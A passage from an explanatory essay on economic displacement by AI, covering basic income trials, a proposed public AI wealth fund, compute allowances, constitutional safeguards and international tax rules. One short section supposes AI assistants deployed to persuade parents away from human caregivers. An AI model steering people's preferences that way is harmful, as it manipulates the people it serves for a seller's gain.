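People who value human work may have no say over who is hired to do it. A patient might want a human translator beside her, but the hospital decides whom to pay. If most income goes to the owners of machines, their tastes will count for far more in the market than everyone else's.

Owners may also value human work. Imas points out that billionaires already buy handmade clothes and commission art. But there may not be enough owners. If 10,000 of them each employed 1,000 people for the pleasure of human service, they would support 10 million people, or one in every 800 people alive today. Those workers would also depend on their employers' whims. Rules and moral commitments can do more than preferences, because a poor citizen's vote counts as much as an owner's, but only while governments have to respect votes. Choosing what to value therefore answers the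 social version of the argument only if the people choosing still have power or can persuade those who do.

People without wages can't solve the problem by paying one another. Suppose a town's residents spend 60 cents of every dollar on food and other goods from machine owners elsewhere, and 40 cents on one another's lessons and haircuts. If the state sends the town $1 million, the residents' spending on one another creates another $667,000 of income. If the state sends nothing, the town soon runs out of money, however much its people enjoy one another's lessons. Imas accepts that demand could collapse if displaced workers had no income. He thinks money will keep flowing to human workers because the rich will keep spending on status, which never satisfies them for long. To earn any of that money, the town would still need something to sell to the rich.

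### Could machines change what people value?

A society might choose to value human teachers and later stop wanting to. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with AI models about political questions. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company selling AI childcare would have an obvious reason to let its assistants persuade parents not to want a human caregiver.

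People can also change their minds without being manipulated. Before Conlon and Schwardmann showed the professional designers what the AI could do, the designers expected their own games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's. Once they had read its idea, they expected their games to sell for less, because they had learned that they were wrong. Parents who had refused a machine teacher might also reasonably change their minds after seeing how happily another child learned from one.

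Commitments and rules offer some protection because they change more slowly than tastes. A congregation that has had human priests for centuries is unlikely to drop them after one persuasive conversation. But its members' children may grow up with machine teachers and see nothing odd about them, and a rule can't make those children miss human teachers if they never had any.

### Prized, or merely liked

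Choosing what to value is most likely to work against the psychological version of the argument, because people can change the standard by which they judge themselves without anyone's permission. The game designers' responses are a small sign of how this might work. About 81 per cent were at least moderately proud of what they had made. Watching an AI design a game lowered their pride by only 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on how much they enjoyed designing. But they had spent less than an hour on the task, and someone who has built a career on such work has far more to lose.

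Much also depends on which standard replaces usefulness. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier describes an emerging consensus that relationships will remain once machines can do everything else, and asks how people would get jobs that depend on relationships. A crane driver can be shy or bad-tempered and still be good at his job, because the ships need unloading whoever does it. If he had to earn his living as a companion or a guide, customers who turned him down would be rejecting him and not just his work. He would be better off under Kittay's standard, since he already meets it and can't be surpassed at it.

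## Which institutions could protect people who are not needed?

A country that decides to keep valuing people whose work machines can do, such as crane drivers, still has to provide them with money and protection every year, even when the people in power would rather not. Some proposals try to keep people useful, some pay them whether or not they are useful, and some try to keep them in control of whoever pays them.

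| Proposal | Who would act | Source of money or power | Where it could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that complements workers | Developers, and governments that fund or tax them | Employers who still need people | A rival sells a machine that works alone |
| An AI agent for every person | Developers and citizens | What each person's agent earns | Owners of more machines outcompete it |
| Universal income | Parliament | Taxes on companies and capital | Any later budget |
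| Public fund | Parliament and the fund's managers | Shares in AI companies | Managers or politicians divert the money |
| Public right to compute | Parliament and data-centre owners | A slice of computing capacity | Owners ration or refuse access |
| Limits on what AI may do | Parliament, regulators and courts | Law, and officials who enforce it | Competitors abroad have no such limits |
| AI delegates for citizens | Citizens and the delegates' makers | Votes, with better advice | Makers steer the delegates, or rulers ignore them |
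| Measuring human influence | Statisticians and researchers | Research budgets | Nobody acts on the figures |

### Keeping people needed

Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make a worker's time more valuable, instead of agents that do her whole job. An agent combines several abilities, such as setting goals, planning and acting, and a developer can build some of these and leave the others to a person. The hospital translator might get software that drafts a discharge letter and marks phrases that may be wrong, and she would make the final decision. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente propose a similar approach.

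Governments could help by taxing labour no more heavily than machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 34 per cent, and software and equipment at about 5 per cent. Suppose a worker and a machine each cost $50,000 before tax. If tax adds 30 per cent to the worker's cost and 5 per cent to the machine's, the worker costs $65,000 and the machine $52,500, so a firm would save money by choosing the machine even if it did almost a fifth less work. Equal rates would remove that bias, but they wouldn't save a job that a machine can do for a tenth of the price.

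Drago and Laine don't expect complementary tools to protect people for ever, but they hope for at least a few years in which voters could organise and more people could acquire a stake in the AI economy. In April 2025 they cited a trend that put machines almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, though they expected breakthroughs to shorten that. Since then models have gone from failing nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them, so counting on the full seven years would be risky.

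In the longer run, they want everybody to have an AI agent that serves their particular needs. The agent would work in the economy, and its owner would keep the earnings and pay tax on them. They also favour cheap open models, powerful chips that people control themselves, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards. Price matters a great deal because a system that costs $20,000 a year is cheap for a company that wants to replace an employee, but the employee may not be able to afford it.

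A crane driver's agent would probably earn him little unless he adds something that others lack, such as knowledge of one awkward harbour, in which case he is still partly needed. If he adds nothing, his agent can do only what every other copy can do, so competition would push its earnings down towards the cost of running it. He would receive little more than the return on the hardware he owns, which for a $3,000 computer returning 10 per cent a year would be $300. Once people stop being useful, the plan therefore becomes a proposal about ownership, and a ban on machines owning assets does not determine which people own the machines.

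### Income without work

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Elon Musk wants a more generous version that he calls "Universal High Income", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed that people own a share of what AI produces (Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

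The three-year American trial of $1,000 a month, which Altman helped to fund, was the largest in recent years. It gave the money to 1,000 people chosen at random and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, that the first group worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their income from other sources was about $1,800 a year lower. Their participation in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower. At the end, 72 per cent of them had jobs, against 74 per cent of the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so they were still about $9,600 a year better off.

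Critics of basic income usually treat the drop in work as its main drawback. That drawback would largely disappear in an economy that didn't need the work.

Cash payments don't always reduce work. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces the abstract of a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in poor and middle-income countries. On average, people who received cash worked more, had more to eat, saved more and had better psychological well-being. They may have worked more because a poor family can use the money to buy tools or start a small business.

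Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed income pilots in the United States in the past decade. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes some in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Pilots like these show how payments affect people while they last, but they can't show whether a government would keep paying people it did not need, because they were designed to be temporary and took place in a country that still needed workers.

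Companies' need for customers gives them only a weak reason to support the payments, except perhaps in a slump. Martin Ford, a futurist whom Mureithi cites, argues that if wages no longer put money in consumers' hands, something else will have to. But an owner who pays $100 in tax and gets it back in sales has still given away $100 worth of goods. In a slump, Ford's argument might persuade owners, because idle machines can serve extra customers at little cost.

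Governments could also distribute computing capacity, or compute. Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's compute to use, sell or donate. If nearly all income came from machines, as it eventually does in Restrepo's model, a share of all compute would be close to a share of the whole economy. But a fixed amount of compute would lose value as its price fell. If the price halved every year, an allowance worth $10,000 today would be worth about $10 in ten years. Its holder would also depend on a data centre's owner to honour the claim.

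### What would a public fund pay?

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half of the country's largest AI companies. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, and the shares would go into a public fund. Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. With a population of 342 million, the sum is

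$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year

$350 billion / 342 million people = about $1,023 each

This assumes that the shares keep their value and that all the money goes to individuals, although the bill would also let the fund pay for education, health care and housing. It also assumes that the companies pay enough in dividends. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit.

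That last assumption is doubtful, because large American technology companies have usually paid out less than 1 per cent of their market value a year. At 0.5 per cent, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $102 per person. To pay out 5 per cent of its market value from its profits, a company would have to earn at least that much every year, and any of that money it spent on new data centres would not reach the public.

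Nobody could live on $1,023 either. An income of $20,000 for every American would cost about $6.8 trillion a year, and at 5 per cent the fund would need $137 trillion, nearly twenty times Sanders's estimate. The companies might grow that much if machines replaced everyone. But a fund that relied on that growth would pay very little while the first crane drivers and clerks were losing their jobs.

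Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would not have bought the shares, but if the shares fell by a quarter and stayed there, the payment would drop to about $770.

The bill would also give the public some control. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the commissioners to block decisions that could cause widespread job losses. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* stresses how much power they would have. Even supporters of the bill have reason to worry about this, since anyone who captured the commission would gain a great deal of influence over the whole industry.

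Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may accept public owners as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that relied on AI dividends would want to protect them and would need its taxpayers less. A public fund could therefore support people while pushing the state towards the dependence on AI income that Drago and Laine fear.

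According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027. But 70 per cent of Americans support the general idea of making AI companies share stock with a public fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). President Trump has talked of making the public "a partner" in the industry, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

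South Korea already has large AI profits to tax because its companies make many of the memory chips used in AI. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed using the extra tax revenue for a "Universal Citizen Dividend". AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reports that markets reacted badly and the president's office said he had given a personal view. *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* (Connor, 2026) reports that in July the government announced a fund that would use the windfall to finance industrial projects and support younger people. The fund would share some of the money, but far less broadly than a yearly payment to every citizen.

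### Keeping people in charge

Payments of this kind depend on the government continuing to make them, so several proposals are meant to keep governments answerable to voters. Drago and Laine want stricter rules on campaign money and corruption. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because a president whose AI systems can draft and carry out orders within hours could otherwise act long before a judge or parliament responded. Citizens could use AI themselves, for example to track which companies lobbied for a bill and what they wanted from it.

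Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They admit that such limits give up some of the benefits of AI, and that companies will try harder to get round a limit the more it costs them. The insurance doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal show how easily a company can get round a requirement for human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

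They also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with politics at machine speed. A crane driver's delegate could read a 900-page budget in a minute, warn him that one clause would cut his payment, and put him in touch with everyone else affected. This would help him most while his vote and his union still had some force. It would help much less if one of the four companies ran the delegate and could decide which clauses it mentioned.

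Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital to see how far the problem has gone. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human interests, but concede that nobody yet has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

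Parliament could legislate now for a basic income that begins automatically if labour's share of national income falls below, say, 50 per cent. Such a law might pass more easily than one that started payments immediately, because it would cost nothing at first. But a later parliament could repeal it just as the payments came due, when the people who needed them had less power to object.

### Promises that outlast the power to enforce them

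In 2019, OpenAI's first investors agreed to receive at most 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, when enormous returns had become much more plausible, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 per cent. That stake was worth a great deal, so the original promise had some effect, but the people it was supposed to restrain were able to renegotiate it before it cost them anything.

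Workers and voters who tried to enforce an old promise after losing their leverage would be in a weaker position than that nonprofit. The promise would have to hold for some reason other than their power to enforce it.

Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty on governments to meet people's basic needs. Constitutions can protect people who have stopped working. The Illinois constitution of 1970, for example, forbids the state to reduce public pensions. When Illinois cut them anyway in 2013 to save money, its supreme court unanimously struck down the cuts. Retired public employees kept the pensions they had been promised while they worked, even though they no longer did anything for the state.

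The exact wording of a legal protection matters. Alaska's constitution protects the capital in the state's oil fund but not the yearly payment to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment, leaving each resident with $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. This happened even though Alaskans could vote and many of them were furious.

Officials in Illinois obeyed the judges, but Stalin's police went on arresting people for what they said even after the Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly. A constitutional right can stop a government that wants to save money if it still obeys its courts, but does very little against a ruler who can ignore the judges because his soldiers are machines.

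*Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology shares. Adults would keep that stake without a yearly vote to renew it, and a government that wanted to seize it would have to break the same property laws that protect the rich. Large owners might therefore defend small owners if they thought their own property would be next.

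However, people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid transition as a warning. A ban on selling would have prevented some of this. But a company can stop paying dividends, or halve small owners' stakes by doubling the number of shares and giving the new ones to insiders, so they would still need honest courts.

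International agreements address a different weakness. A government may want to keep its promises but fear losing companies to countries that tax them less. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026, after American politicians had threatened retaliatory taxes, the countries exempted groups based in the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, from the main rules of the tax.

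A treaty has one advantage over a constitution, which is that foreign governments could still use their armies and markets to enforce it after a country's citizens have lost all their power. But they would need a reason to do so. Governments often retaliate when another country undercuts their companies, but very rarely when it cuts its own people's pensions.

Of these three, widely spread ownership seems most likely to last, because it needs the fewest new decisions and gives some powerful people a reason to defend it. Adding a constitutional right for people who lose their shares would make it safer. Neither would be enough to protect people from a ruler with an obedient automated army.

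Some of the protection might have to be built into the machines. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse to break the law. Drones that would not fire on a lawful protest could provide some of the protection that reluctant conscripts once did, even when armies no longer needed conscripts. A ruler might still change the law or retrain the drones, so no single office should be able to do either. Citizens would have to win this arrangement while the army was still mostly human, because afterwards they could not insist on it.

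### Could a generous country keep up?

Drago and Laine fear that generous states would fall behind. The usual reply is that AI would make generosity cheap, but that depends on whether people receive a fixed quantity of goods or a fixed share of the economy.

In the earlier example of countries whose machines build more machines, the harsh country spends 60 per cent of its machines' time on building and grows by 20 per cent a year. Two generous countries start with the same number of machines but at first spend only 50 per cent of their machines' time on building, and use the 10 per cent this frees to make goods for their people. One of them always supplies the same quantity of goods, while the other always gives its people 10 per cent of its machines' time, however many machines it has.

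| Machines, compared with the harsh country | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People receive a fixed quantity | 79% | 75% | 75% |
| People receive a fixed share | 65% | 35% | 12% |

If the generous country gives its people a fixed quantity of support, its economy ends up about a quarter smaller than its rival's, and the gap stops growing. That could still decide a close war, but an alliance of generous countries might make up the difference. Most of the loss comes in the first ten years, when there are few machines and supporting people takes a large part of what the machines make. The argument that protecting people takes few resources is therefore weakest during the transition, when people are also losing their jobs.

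A fixed quantity would still leave people comfortable but without much influence. Ownership could ease this problem, because citizens who owned many of the machines could live on a small part of the income and use the rest to build more machines. This would preserve most of their share without slowing the country's growth.

The calculation leaves out land and energy, whose prices could rise beyond what a guaranteed sum of money would cover. Guaranteeing people food, heating and housing directly would therefore be safer.
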